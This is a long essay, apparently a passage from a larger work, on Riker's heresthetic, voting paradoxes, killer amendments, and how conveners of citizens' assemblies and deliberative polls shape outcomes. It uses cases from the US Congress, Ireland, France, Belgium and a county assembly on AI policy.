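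Shepsle's *Rule Breaking and Political Imagination* distinguishes breaking a rule from finding an ingenious way round it. Shepsle still thinks rules channel most behaviour most of the time. Structure-induced equilibrium is therefore a good account of what happens while members obey the rules, but it cannot predict when they will stop.

In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) began to build a theory of that choice. In their model, members first learn what situation they are in and then decide whether to follow the existing rules, change them by the proper procedure or break them. Breaking them is more tempting for members who do badly under the rules and have no quick, lawful way to change them. It is also risky, because the rule breaker has to guess how everyone else will respond. Muthoo and Shepsle admit that little is known about how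 often it happens. Their examples, which include Julius Caesar marching his army into Rome, show that a majority or a strong enough faction can overturn an institution's rules. But these examples are memorable partly because they are unusual, so they don't show how secure the rules are in an ordinary year.

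## Heresthetic: winning by changing the question

People who expect to lose a vote, and who can't change the rules or get away with breaking them, may still be able to change what the vote is about. William Riker called this heresthetic, a word he coined in the early 1980s from the Greek for choosing. His *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) sets out the theory, and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) describes politicians who practised it.

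Körösényi, in *Stuck in Escher's staircase*, quotes the definition of heresthetic from Riker's last book. A heresthetician arranges the options so that the structure of the situation drives even unwilling people to support the heresthetician's purpose.

Riker contrasted heresthetic with rhetoric, which is persuasion. Someone who convinces member C of the budget committee that the town needs parks has changed what C wants. A heresthetician takes C's wants as they are and looks for a choice in which they lead C to vote the way the heresthetician wants. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, a colleague and a former student of Riker's, write in their memoir of him, *William Harrison Riker*, that this interest grew out of asking what politicians do to avoid being thrown out of office.

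Heresthetic also differs from the framing effects that psychologists study, in which people answer the same question differently because of its wording. Patients may accept an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate but refuse it when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. A patient who noticed that the two rates are equivalent would have no reason to answer differently. Heresthetic changes something that voters have a reason to care about, so it can work even on those who understand the tactic.

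Heresthetic doesn't require lying either. Körösényi retells Riker's story of Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington State who wanted to stop the US government from moving nerve gas from Okinawa through his state. Everyone expected the Senate to approve the move. A danger to one state rarely wins many votes from other states, so Magnuson argued that the president had made an agreement with Japan without asking the Senate. Senators from every state already shared that objection, so he didn't have to convince anybody that the gas was dangerous, and the Senate passed his amendment.

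### Three devices

Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, traces three forms of heresthetic through Riker's two books. One is control of the agenda, which includes ordering the votes, refusing to put a question to a vote, and adding an option that nobody expects to win. Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, gives an example in which the option with the most first choices wins. Four voters favour one option, three favour another, and no other option has as much support. If one of the three can add an option that splits the four into two pairs, the option with three supporters wins.

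Another device is strategic voting, which means voting against one's real preference to get a better result. A voter may do this with later votes in a series in mind, or may back a second choice because the first has no chance. Controlling the agenda usually takes an office or a good deal of inside knowledge, but any voter can vote strategically.

The third is adding an issue to the decision or removing one, which Riker suggested might be the most common. Members of a majority who agree on one issue may disagree on another, so a loser who gets the second issue into the decision can split them.

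Suppose the budget committee is deciding only how much new money to give parks. Any figure B proposes will lose, because A and C want none. B then moves to settle roads at the same time and proposes (4,2), which passes because C will accept the park money to get the road money.

A has now lost but can use the same device. A can offer C a budget of (0,1), which both of them prefer to (4,2). Or A can try to remove the second issue again by asking for separate votes on parks and roads, both of which A would win. B's move would have failed if C had not wanted road money.

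Magnuson's manoeuvre was a little different, because it gave senators new grounds for judging the old options. Suppose the committee must choose between two million for parks, (2,0), and two million for roads, (0,2). B will vote for parks and C for roads, so the decision falls to A, who dislikes both equally. If B can turn the discussion to the traffic that new roads bring, A may come to dislike road spending more than park spending and vote for parks. A's ideal point is still (0,0), and neither option has changed.

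Körösényi thinks cases like this undermine Riker's claim that heresthetic leaves preferences alone. If people rank options differently once a new consideration comes up, then heresthetic has changed their preferences, or at least what those preferences mean in politics. Others reply that only the context has changed. The objection has force in A's case, since B may have had to persuade A that traffic matters, but much less when B adds roads to the motion, because C's ranking of every possible budget stays the same.

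### Lincoln's question at Freeport

Riker's best-known example comes from the 1858 Senate race in Illinois, when the Republican Abraham Lincoln challenged the Democratic senator Stephen Douglas. Douglas held that settlers in each western territory should decide whether to allow slavery. This position let northern and southern Democrats stay in one party. But in 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories, which suggested that settlers couldn't ban it either.

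At Freeport on 27 August, Lincoln asked whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood. Answering no would offend the Illinois voters Douglas needed that autumn, and answering yes would offend the southern Democrats he would need to become president. Douglas said yes, arguing that slavery could not survive where local laws did not protect it, and he kept his Senate seat. In 1860 the Democrats split and ran two candidates for president, and Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the popular vote.

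Riker considered this a pure example of heresthetic. Lincoln needed only to make Douglas answer a question that divided Douglas's supporters, not to change anyone's mind about slavery. Riker saw this move as part of a longer Republican effort to break up a dominant Democratic coalition by putting slavery at the centre of politics.

It is less clear that Lincoln planned the result or that the question caused it. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858* relates that Lincoln's friends met him at Dixon beforehand and, according to his law partner William Herndon, objected to the questions. With the benefit of hindsight, people later took Lincoln's reply to mean that he was giving up the Senate to win the presidency. Douglas had given the same answer in earlier speeches, and had already angered the South in 1857 by opposing a proslavery constitution for Kansas.

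The Democratic split may not have decided the election. Lincoln had outright majorities in enough states to win the Electoral College even if all his opponents' votes had gone to one candidate. But a united Democratic Party might have campaigned better, so the vote totals don't rule out that the split mattered. The case illustrates the logic of a dilemma well, but it is weak evidence that one question changed the course of American politics.

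### The Powell amendment

Roll-call votes document the other case. In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, moved to deny the money to states that did not comply with the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the House adopted his amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192. The House then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

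Riker concluded that a majority had wanted the original bill and that the amendment had killed it. His account depends on three blocs, none of them a majority alone.

| Bloc | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of both aid and desegregation | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats who wanted aid | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Opponents of federal aid, mostly Republicans | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

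These rankings form a majority cycle. The first two blocs prefer the original bill to no bill, the last two prefer no bill to the amended bill, and the supporters of desegregation and the opponents of aid prefer the amended bill to the original.

The opponents of aid may have ranked the amended bill last and voted for the amendment only to defeat the whole measure. If so, there was no cycle, and strategic voting defeated the unamended bill, which would have beaten both alternatives in sincere votes. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, notes that Riker's first version allowed for either explanation. Riker's second version dropped the cycle and kept the strategic voting. Neither explanation requires Powell to have wanted the bill to fail.

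Powell's allies could have saved the bill by voting against his amendment. Riker argued that they didn't because their constituents would not have forgiven a vote that looked like support for segregation.

Riker's account depends on only a modest number of southern votes. If everyone who voted for the amended bill also preferred the original to nothing, the original could have passed with the support of 16 of the 224 members who voted no. Several scholars still doubted that enough southern Democrats had ever supported it. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, reports later evidence that supports Riker. C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues found the party's headcounts from before the vote, in which many southern Democrats said yes or leaned that way. By those counts, the original bill would have passed easily.

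Mackie's strongest evidence is that the northern members who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 voted strategically when the same issues came up again in 1957. If they could explain such a vote to their constituents in 1957, fear of those constituents is a poor explanation for their votes in 1956. They may instead have learned from the first defeat, in which case the manoeuvre works best on people who haven't seen it before.

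The headcounts suggest that the amendment probably did kill the bill, but the 1957 votes cast doubt on Riker's explanation of why its supporters let that happen. Such amendments were not always fatal. The House adopted a similar Powell amendment to a later school bill by 218 to 181 (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*), and then passed that bill in 1960.

### From manipulation to the popular will

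Riker went much further, concluding from the theorems and these cases that election results do not reveal what the people want. Dowding (2006) reconstructs the argument in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, roughly as follows.

1. Populists, in Riker's sense of the word, believe that the result of a vote expresses the will of the people.
2. Different reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and no rule is clearly the right one.
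3. Keeping to majority rule does not solve the problem, because on several issues the core is normally empty and the result then depends on the agenda.
4. People can also vote strategically, and observers see only their votes, so nobody can be sure which results are free of manipulation.
5. A result therefore cannot be taken as the people's will. Voting can still remove bad officials, and that is enough to justify it.

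The claim about voting rules rests on a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required such a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship meets these requirements.

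Kurrild-Klitgaard repeats one of Riker's examples of this in practice. Scientists planning a space mission to Jupiter and Saturn ranked the possible sets of trajectories. Two voting methods picked one set, two other methods picked another, and a simple count of first choices would have picked a third.

For strategic voting, Riker relied on theorems by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. They showed that under any non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating a preference. Drawing a ballot at random avoids this but leaves the result to chance.

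In Riker's view of democracy, "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more". Mackie objected that if results are arbitrary, officials have no reason to behave well, since voters may remove them anyway. Dowding replies that Riker never meant that results are random. Results can fail to express a popular will and still go against corrupt or incompetent officials more often than not, which gives officials a reason to behave well.

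The step about manipulation is the weakest. Even if some results are manipulated without our knowing it, we may still be able to know that others are genuine. Riker's case studies also seem to count against him. To show that somebody manipulated the House in 1956, he had to work out what its members really wanted, which, as Mackie points out, Riker said we cannot learn from votes. Riker's argument needs manipulation to be common, and that is an empirical question.

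### How often cycles and killer amendments occur

Early calculations suggested that cycles would be very common, but they assumed that every ranking is equally likely for every voter. Under that assumption, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. Real voters' rankings resemble one another, and Mackie argues in *Is Democracy Impossible?* that even a mild resemblance makes the reasonable voting rules tend to agree.

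Riker estimated how voters ranked the four candidates in the 1860 presidential election and found a cycle among three of them, with different voting rules giving different winners. In the chapter *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie finds that five rules all choose Douglas, and that four of them rank the candidates identically. Nobody polled voters about their second choices in 1860, so both men had to guess. The disagreement mainly shows that Riker's most famous cycle depends on guesses that other scholars need not share.

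Mackie then examined the other published stories of cycles he could find, and he continues this work in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*. According to Dowding, critics say that Riker's school searched nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. Mackie argues that in each example the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak.

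Broader counts support his view that cycles are rare, but not the claim that they are mythical. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports a survey by Adrian Van Deemen of the studies that looked for cycles in real decisions. Those studies found a cycle in about 9 to 10 per cent of 265 cases. Malthe Munkøe examined how parties chose mayors after the 2009 Danish local elections and found likely cycles in 4 of 97 cases.

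Warren D. Smith found a likely cycle in Romania's presidential election of the same year. Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in the run-off with 50.33 per cent of the vote, but polls suggested that a majority preferred Crin Antonescu to Băsescu, and that Geoană would have beaten Antonescu.

We can't infer from these figures how often cycles occur in politics as a whole, because scholars choose which decisions to study. Few of the studies in Van Deemen's survey covered committees, boards or cabinets. In theory, cycles are more likely in these bodies than in a large electorate, because a small group is more likely to have a large yolk. Van Deemen thought the evidence was too limited to say whether the paradox matters in practice.

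Other researchers have counted killer amendments, which cause a bill that would have passed to fail. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, a majority must prefer the original bill to present law, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer present law to the amended bill. If the bill's supporters expect the amended bill to fail, they can vote against the amendment even if they like it, so in theory far-sighted voting should always defeat killer amendments.

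Killer amendments nearly always fail to defeat a bill. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 amendments that people in Congress described as killers between 1993 and 1996, and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for successful killer amendments among the 134 measures that the House defeated on a recorded final vote between 1953 and 2004. Of these measures, 26 had first been amended by recorded vote. After analysing the voting patterns and reading about the debates, they identified five likely killers, including Powell's.

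Jenkins and Munger, in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003), trace these exceptions to political limits on strategic voting. Such an amendment raises an issue that constituents care about and easily understand, so a member who votes against it for tactical reasons may lose their trust. All five killer amendments that scholars had identified before Finocchiaro and Jenkins's search concerned race.

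Historians usually have to infer whether a defeated bill would have passed without an amendment, because the unamended bill never gets a vote. In one case, the House did later vote on the unamended bill. In the years after the Civil War, an amendment about race led to the defeat of a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, and the original bill came back for a vote two months later.

These counts show that experienced legislators seldom fall for the most familiar version of the trick, but they miss manoeuvres that leave no roll call. Leaders may keep a bill off the floor because they fear an amendment, or use their control of the agenda to stop somebody from offering one. The counts also reveal little about heresthetic outside legislatures, where nobody records a vote on whether to raise a new issue.

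### What Riker's defenders reply

Dowding accepts much of Mackie's history but still thinks Riker was right about the popular will. One of his arguments concerns the Borda count, the voting rule Mackie favours, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. In his example, five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. The business school people rank beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first.

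| Drinks on the list | Points for coffee | Points for beer |
|---|---|---|
| Six, with beer the only alcohol | 40 | 25 |
| Ten, after adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka | 56 | 61 |
| The same ten, with strategic voting by the theologians | 56 | 45 |

An organiser who wants alcohol at the reception can get it without changing anyone's opinion of coffee or beer, by adding stronger drinks to the list. The theologians then rank beer above those drinks, which gives it points. The theologians can undo this by pretending to like beer least of all. Dowding doesn't think any of these totals represents the group's true will. He argues that if the theologians deserve a non-alcoholic drink, it is because we respect their refusal of alcohol, and that a right would protect them better than a voting rule.

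He also thinks the rarity of cycles in elections proves less than it seems to. A ballot with two candidates cannot produce a cycle, and one with four leaves out almost everyone the voters might have preferred. Parties and rules remove most of the options before anybody votes. If results depend on such choices, as Riker argued, then agenda control partly explains why few cycles are observed.

This saves the argument by changing it somewhat. No election reveals the popular will if that means people's complete rankings of every conceivable policy, but few democrats ever claimed that one could. They usually claim that voters preferred the winner to the alternatives on offer. Mackie's evidence supports that weaker claim in most elections, though it doesn't show who decided what those alternatives would be.

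Dowding also complains that Mackie left out the case of the flying club, whose choice of aircraft Plott and Levine helped to steer, because Mackie found it distasteful. It is one of the clearest cases on record. Plott and Levine knew things about the members' preferences that the members did not know about each other, and Dowding regards this as the main lesson of the case. It may also explain why the manipulation worked in a club but seldom works in Congress, where party leaders and colleagues warn members about what is coming.

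Ingham (2013) observes that the main reply to Riker, which Mackie developed furthest, challenges a factual premise about the paradoxes of voting. Such a defence depends on conditions that may not hold in every group. Ingham updates Riker's critique but thinks it supports a republican theory of democracy rather than the liberal one Riker preferred.

### Is heresthetic wrong?

Dowding defends manipulation by comparing it with haggling. Suppose a seller who would take £280,000 for a house asks for £320,000, a buyer who would pay £300,000 offers £260,000, and they settle on £290,000. Both hid the price they would accept, yet most people would call the sale fair. Dowding sees no reason to hold voters to a stricter standard. If everyone has full information, they can also answer one manipulation with another, as the theologians did.

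Dowding and Martin van Hees extended the defence in a 2008 article, *In Praise of Manipulation*. They considered the complaints that strategic voting is insincere and that it lacks transparency, and concluded that neither should worry democrats.

This argument is persuasive about strategic voting, which every voter may use, but less so about control of the agenda. The opposing view is that people can choose freely among options they had no say in setting. A council that votes between two versions of a road scheme has not decided to build a road. If someone kept "no road" off the list, the vote makes it look as though the members agreed to a road when they were never asked whether they wanted one. Either side can also refuse to trade when haggling, whereas a voter has to live with the result.

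Riker's own defence of democracy is that officials behave well because they expect voters to judge them. Körösényi argues that this mechanism weakens if politicians can also influence the issues on which voters judge them. A government with a poor record on housing, for example, would rather fight the next election on crime. Its opponents will try to turn attention back to housing, so the danger is greatest where one side has far more control over what people discuss.

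Adding an issue can also draw attention away from evidence about the original one. Drew, Endo and Noguchi study campaigns to merge local governments and conclude that good timing and careful control of the dimensions of debate can make disputes about the facts peripheral. They offer this finding to help supporters of mergers, but a resident who wanted to know whether a merger would save money might reasonably object to the tactic.

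But a rule against raising new issues would mostly protect whoever is already winning. Shepsle (2003), in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*, stresses the role of out-of-power politicians as they try to change their fortunes. The opponents of slavery were such losers for decades, and they gained power partly by making other people take a position on slavery. Whether such a move does harm depends a good deal on whether others can see it and respond. Magnuson made his argument openly to senators who could have rejected it, while Plott and Levine's fellow club members did not know that anyone was steering them.

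Anyone can raise a new issue, but it works only if enough people already care about it. Policy & Politics' *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes policy-makers who, after failing to persuade, win by appealing to attitudes that the earlier debate had left dormant. Magnuson's constitutional argument could not have won in a Senate that did not care about its own powers. Most losers who look for an existing disagreement or loyalty to use will not find one in time.

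## Conveners of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Some democratic theorists reply to Riker that discussion can prevent the majority cycles on which much agenda control depends. They expect people who discuss an issue to come to see it along one shared dimension, such as from cheap but dirty energy to clean but expensive energy, while still disagreeing about the best point on it. Preferences would then be single-peaked, as they were in the vote on a single budget, and no cycle could arise.

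In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing the issue and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets over several weekends and votes on recommendations. In both, a convener organises the forum and decides what question it addresses, which options it considers, who takes part and how its results are used.

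### What discussion did in nine polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) published the first empirical test in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues in total. A group of a hundred or more people will almost never have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came.

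The measure, S, is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along the same left-to-right order of the options. If the best order fits 80 people out of 100, S is 0.8. When nobody is indifferent between options, S is at least two-thirds with three options, one-third with four and about 0.13 with five, so comparisons between issues with different numbers of options are rough.

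| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | +0.116 |
| High (Australian republic, British monarchy, New Haven airport) | 3 | −0.006 |
| All issues | 13 | +0.101 |

S did not rise on the high-attention issues, perhaps because people had already discussed them a lot. Growing agreement does not fully explain the increases on other issues, because participants' first choices became slightly more divided on average. S rose by 0.147 among the participants who knew most at the end and by only 0.052 among the rest. This suggests that some of the change came from learning about the issue, though people who learn a lot in a weekend may also differ from others in other ways.

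On all 13 issues in these polls, some option already beat or tied with every other before the discussion began, so the polls could not show discussion removing a cycle at the top of the majority's preferences. List and colleagues found in simulations that an unbeaten option is more likely to exist when S is higher, so discussion may well protect other groups from cycles. The majority winner changed on 8 of the 13 issues. This means a convener who influences a weekend's discussion can affect the result even where there is no cycle to exploit.

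### A shared dimension among the listed options

Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles only among the listed options, and the convener may have written the list. Suppose a convener puts one of three questions to the budget committee, whose members want (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6).

| Question | Options (parks, roads) | Majority winner | Unlisted policy that would beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more should parks get? | (0,0), (2,0), (4,0) | (0,0) | (3,3) |
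| How should parks and roads share 4 million? | (4,0), (2,2), (0,4) | (2,2) | (3,3) |
| How should parks and roads share 6 million? | (6,0), (3,3), (0,6) | (3,3) | (4,0) |

On each list, all three members have single-peaked preferences and one option beats both others. The members could discuss the question fully, agree on what it was about and vote on the options in any order without changing the result. But the convener would still have determined the winner by choosing which question to ask.

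Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic shows the same problem in a real vote. Voters chose to keep the Queen rather than have a president appointed by parliament. A national election study surveyed 3,439 people immediately afterwards. According to List and colleagues, majorities of the respondents ranked a directly elected president above each of these options, but the ballot did not offer one.

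In the deliberative poll before the referendum, the majority winner changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. The best-fitting order of the options changed too, with the appointed president replacing the elected one in the middle. Neither changed among people who had answered the first questionnaire but did not attend, so the event probably caused both changes. Discussion can therefore change the dimension along which people order the options.

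A convener may also suggest the dimension, perhaps without meaning to. S rose most, from 0.515 to 0.803, on whether the towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. The options were full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share and state requirements to share. These run in an obvious order from least to most compulsion, and participants may have picked up that order partly from the wording. Someone else might have written options about which towns would gain and which would lose. But S also rose on most of the issues whose options had no obvious order, so people can apparently build a shared dimension for themselves.

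*Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) formally models group deliberation. Each member begins with a view of which features of the options are relevant, and the outcome depends on how these views combine into a common one. Anyone who can influence which features seem relevant therefore has some power over the decision.

### The choices a convener makes

A convener sets the question, lists any options, prepares the briefing and picks the witnesses. The convener also directs the facilitators, decides who drafts the proposals, designs the ballot and decides what happens to the result, or settles these matters with whoever commissioned the event. A 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, on how the county government should use AI illustrates most of these choices.

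The organiser was Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League. Barrett and Greene explain that it sent 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents, most of whom took part. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 participants, although some accounts give 40.

Civic Genius had been looking for places to hold assemblies, and two county councilmembers, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, suggested AI as the subject. The council voted 3–1 to go ahead, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The question, according to the organiser's announcement, National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, was how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. This wording presupposes that the county should use AI. Some assembly members arrived wanting it to use none, and one of them, Hillary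 Moralez, told KNKX that she had since accepted that stopping everything was "completely not an option". The discussions may have persuaded her, but a member who still wanted no AI would have had to argue against the question itself.

Deliberative polls and assemblies differ most in how their options are set. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that participants in a deliberative poll choose from a restricted, predefined set. A poll needs fixed options so that it can compare answers before and after the discussion, but their wording can vary. In the Texas polls, which electric utilities commissioned, most of the lists had a single option for new fossil fuel plants, while one listed coal and natural gas separately. For a poll on democratic reform, the organisers had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals, according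 to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. A mixed panel makes a partisan list less likely, but it may still leave out ideas that neither side of the profession takes seriously.

Snohomish's members had no list of options. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, said beforehand that they would write whatever recommendations they wanted. Without a list, a convener cannot leave out a particular proposal unless it falls outside the question.

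There is less evidence about briefings. In the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing. S on revenue sharing rose mostly or entirely while each half was discussing it, so reading the briefing at home cannot explain much of the increase. But the organisers had tried to balance the briefing material, and the experiment did not test the effect of a slanted one.

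The Snohomish briefing listed AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras and a system that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were surprised, and one wondered aloud why they were there if the county was already using AI. The list gave members facts they needed, but it made the present policy look harder to reverse.

The witnesses included law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. Several members wanted to question the staff whose work they were writing rules for, and Nehring had recommended sending some from the IT department. The county executive's office kept them away, saying it wanted to protect the assembly's independence. That may have been the reason, but members then could not ask the people who ran the systems how the systems worked. In this case the convener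 did not fully control who the witnesses were.

The sharpest complaint was about facilitation. Jessica Rhodes, who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, said that facilitators dismissed the subject and steered members back to the question. Youngblood told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, that the organisers had to stay on the question because the council wanted guidance on it. Both accounts can be true, because keeping members to that question left little room to discuss data centres. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the organisers put them in an appendix to the final report.

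The members drafted the proposals themselves, posted them on the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others thought 5 per cent would be better. Because anyone could suggest an amendment, the organisers had much less control than if they had written the proposals themselves for a yes-or-no vote.

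The ballot required 80 per cent support for each recommendation. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. One that failed was for the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 79 per cent support, which would be 23 of 29 votes if everyone voted, one short of passing. A high threshold makes it harder for anyone to push through a narrow proposal, but it also favours the fallback, which here was to make no formal recommendation. The organisers softened this effect by reporting proposals with between 50 and 80 per cent support in a separate category.

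The county council then had to decide what to do with the results. Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt all the recommendations but that he hoped to pass as many as possible. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognized the assembly in July. Recognition does not commit the council to any of the 35 proposals, but under the original plan it was supposed to explain publicly which ones it would adopt, which it would not, and why.

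### The Irish ballots on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 ordinary members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. Between November 2016 and April 2017 it considered Article 40.3.3 of the constitution. The article's central passage, which voters added in 1983 as the Eighth Amendment, gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out abortion in almost all cases. Parliament chose the topic, but the Assembly recorded on the ballot paper that it could make any recommendations it saw fit.

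The organisers wrote the first draft of the ballot. They told members that they had spent perhaps 15 hours on it with an expert advisory group (Citizens' Assembly, 2023). Members received the draft before Easter, well ahead of the final weekend. According to a Citizens' Assembly (2017) note, staff at Ireland's earlier Constitutional Convention had drafted the ballots overnight, though members there could also have them changed.

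| Ballot | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the article in full, or not | 87% against keeping it in full |
| 2 | Repeal it, or replace or amend it | 56% for replacing or amending it |
| 3 | Authorise parliament to legislate on abortion, or deal with abortion directly in the constitution | 57% for authorising parliament (51–38) |
| 4 | For each listed reason, whether abortion should be lawful and up to what stage | Lawful on request up to 12 weeks, with later limits for some reasons |

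Under the rules in the draft from the Citizens' Assembly (2023), a majority for keeping the article would have ended the voting. If the article lost, it could not return, whereas in the United States Congress the present policy is an option in the final vote. The Irish order could have led to a result that a majority liked less than the existing article, because people who agree in rejecting it may want different replacements. This was unlikely, with 87 per cent against keeping it.

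The sequence probably helped the option that won the third ballot. If about as many members voted in the second ballot as in the third, roughly 50 chose to replace or amend the article and 39 chose repeal. Most of the 38 who later wanted the constitution to deal with abortion directly had presumably been among the 50. If all 38 had, only about 12 members preferred authorising parliament at first, and the rest of that option's 51 votes came from people who had wanted repeal. If members had instead voted once, each for their favourite of the three options, the eventual winner might have come last.

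Authorising parliament was a reasonable middle course between deleting the article and writing new rules into the constitution, so the result was not a trick. If the 38 members on the losing side preferred authorising parliament to repeal, that option would have beaten each of the other two head to head. But the meaning of the second vote became clear only after the third. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*, attributes some of the public confusion about the vote against repeal to the order of the ballots. A vote to replace the article could sound like a vote to keep some constitutional protection for the unborn, but Laffoy explained that the assembly's choice would leave the law solely to parliament (98FM, *Citizen’s Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*).

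The members also changed the ballot. They discussed the second question but kept its wording, and they had the third mention the rights of the pregnant woman as well as those of the unborn, as TheJournal.ie reported. They changed the fourth more, and its list of reasons for an abortion grew from eight in the organisers' draft to 13 in the final version. TheJournal.ie noted that members had added a question about socio-economic reasons and questions about a "risk" to the mother, where an earlier draft had mentioned only a "serious risk". The changes were extensive enough to delay the final vote, according to The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017).

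At least one addition affected the outcome. SpunOut's *Major reforms proposed to Ireland's abortion laws* shows that the assembly recommended allowing abortion up to 22 weeks for socio-economic reasons, but only up to 12 weeks on request. On the organisers' draft, a member who thought that poverty could justify an abortion at 18 weeks could have said so only by supporting abortion on request at that stage. Most members turned out to hold a position that they could not have expressed on that draft.

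Members could also write suggestions on a form, the Citizens' Assembly's *Member Reflective Exercise* (2017). TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) describes five further recommendations that the organisers drew from members' own views, including one to improve sex education in schools.

A parliamentary committee then considered the assembly's report, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved replacing the article with a clause that lets parliament legislate on abortion. The resulting law allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks, as the assembly had proposed, but omits the socio-economic ground that members had added to the assembly's ballot. Members had been able to correct the convener's list of options, but they had no power to change the options parliament chose.

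### The French promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020. The government asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The question left the means open but fixed the minimum target, so members were not deciding whether France should cut emissions or whether a smaller cut would do.

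Macron had promised to submit the convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to put them into effect directly by regulation. If he had kept this promise literally, the members would have been agenda setters, because parliament or the voters would have voted on the proposals as written and the government could not have kept any from a vote.

The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three of them at the end of June 2020, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour and a levy on large dividends. Ministers then worked out how to carry out many of the others, which let them change the content. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the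 constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. They were not neutral, since they were judging what happened to their own work, and the government could reply that much of it had entered the law in some form. A president also cannot bind parliament, which can amend bills. But the promise was about what parliament would receive, and the government itself changed that on the three rejected proposals and the flight limit. An assembly that cannot put its own text to a vote depends on whoever can, even after a public promise.

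### Letting citizens choose the topic

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking community of Belgium, has tried to take the choice of topics away from politicians. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from residents who have already taken part in an assembly. The council chooses topics and calls a separate assembly, also drawn by lot, to deliberate on each one. Members of the public, political parties and the government can suggest topics but cannot decide which ones the council takes up.

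The council has used its power repeatedly, so in one sense this has worked. Its early topics included care for people who need it, inclusive schooling and affordable housing. Parliament has to discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for rejecting any. It is harder to tell how much the assemblies have changed policy, since a government may accept recommendations that match its own plans.

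The council's power is limited because recommendations are meant to concern matters within the community's own powers, which rules out many national questions, and parliament decides which recommendations to adopt. Choosing among several topics can produce a majority cycle, just as choosing among policies can, so the council's own procedure may affect which topic wins. Still, the arrangement makes it much harder for a government to keep an awkward subject off the agenda or to call an assembly only when it expects a welcome answer. The people who deliberate still don't choose their own topic, even if the body that chooses it now consists of citizens drawn by lot.

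## The convener's choices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public-input exercises

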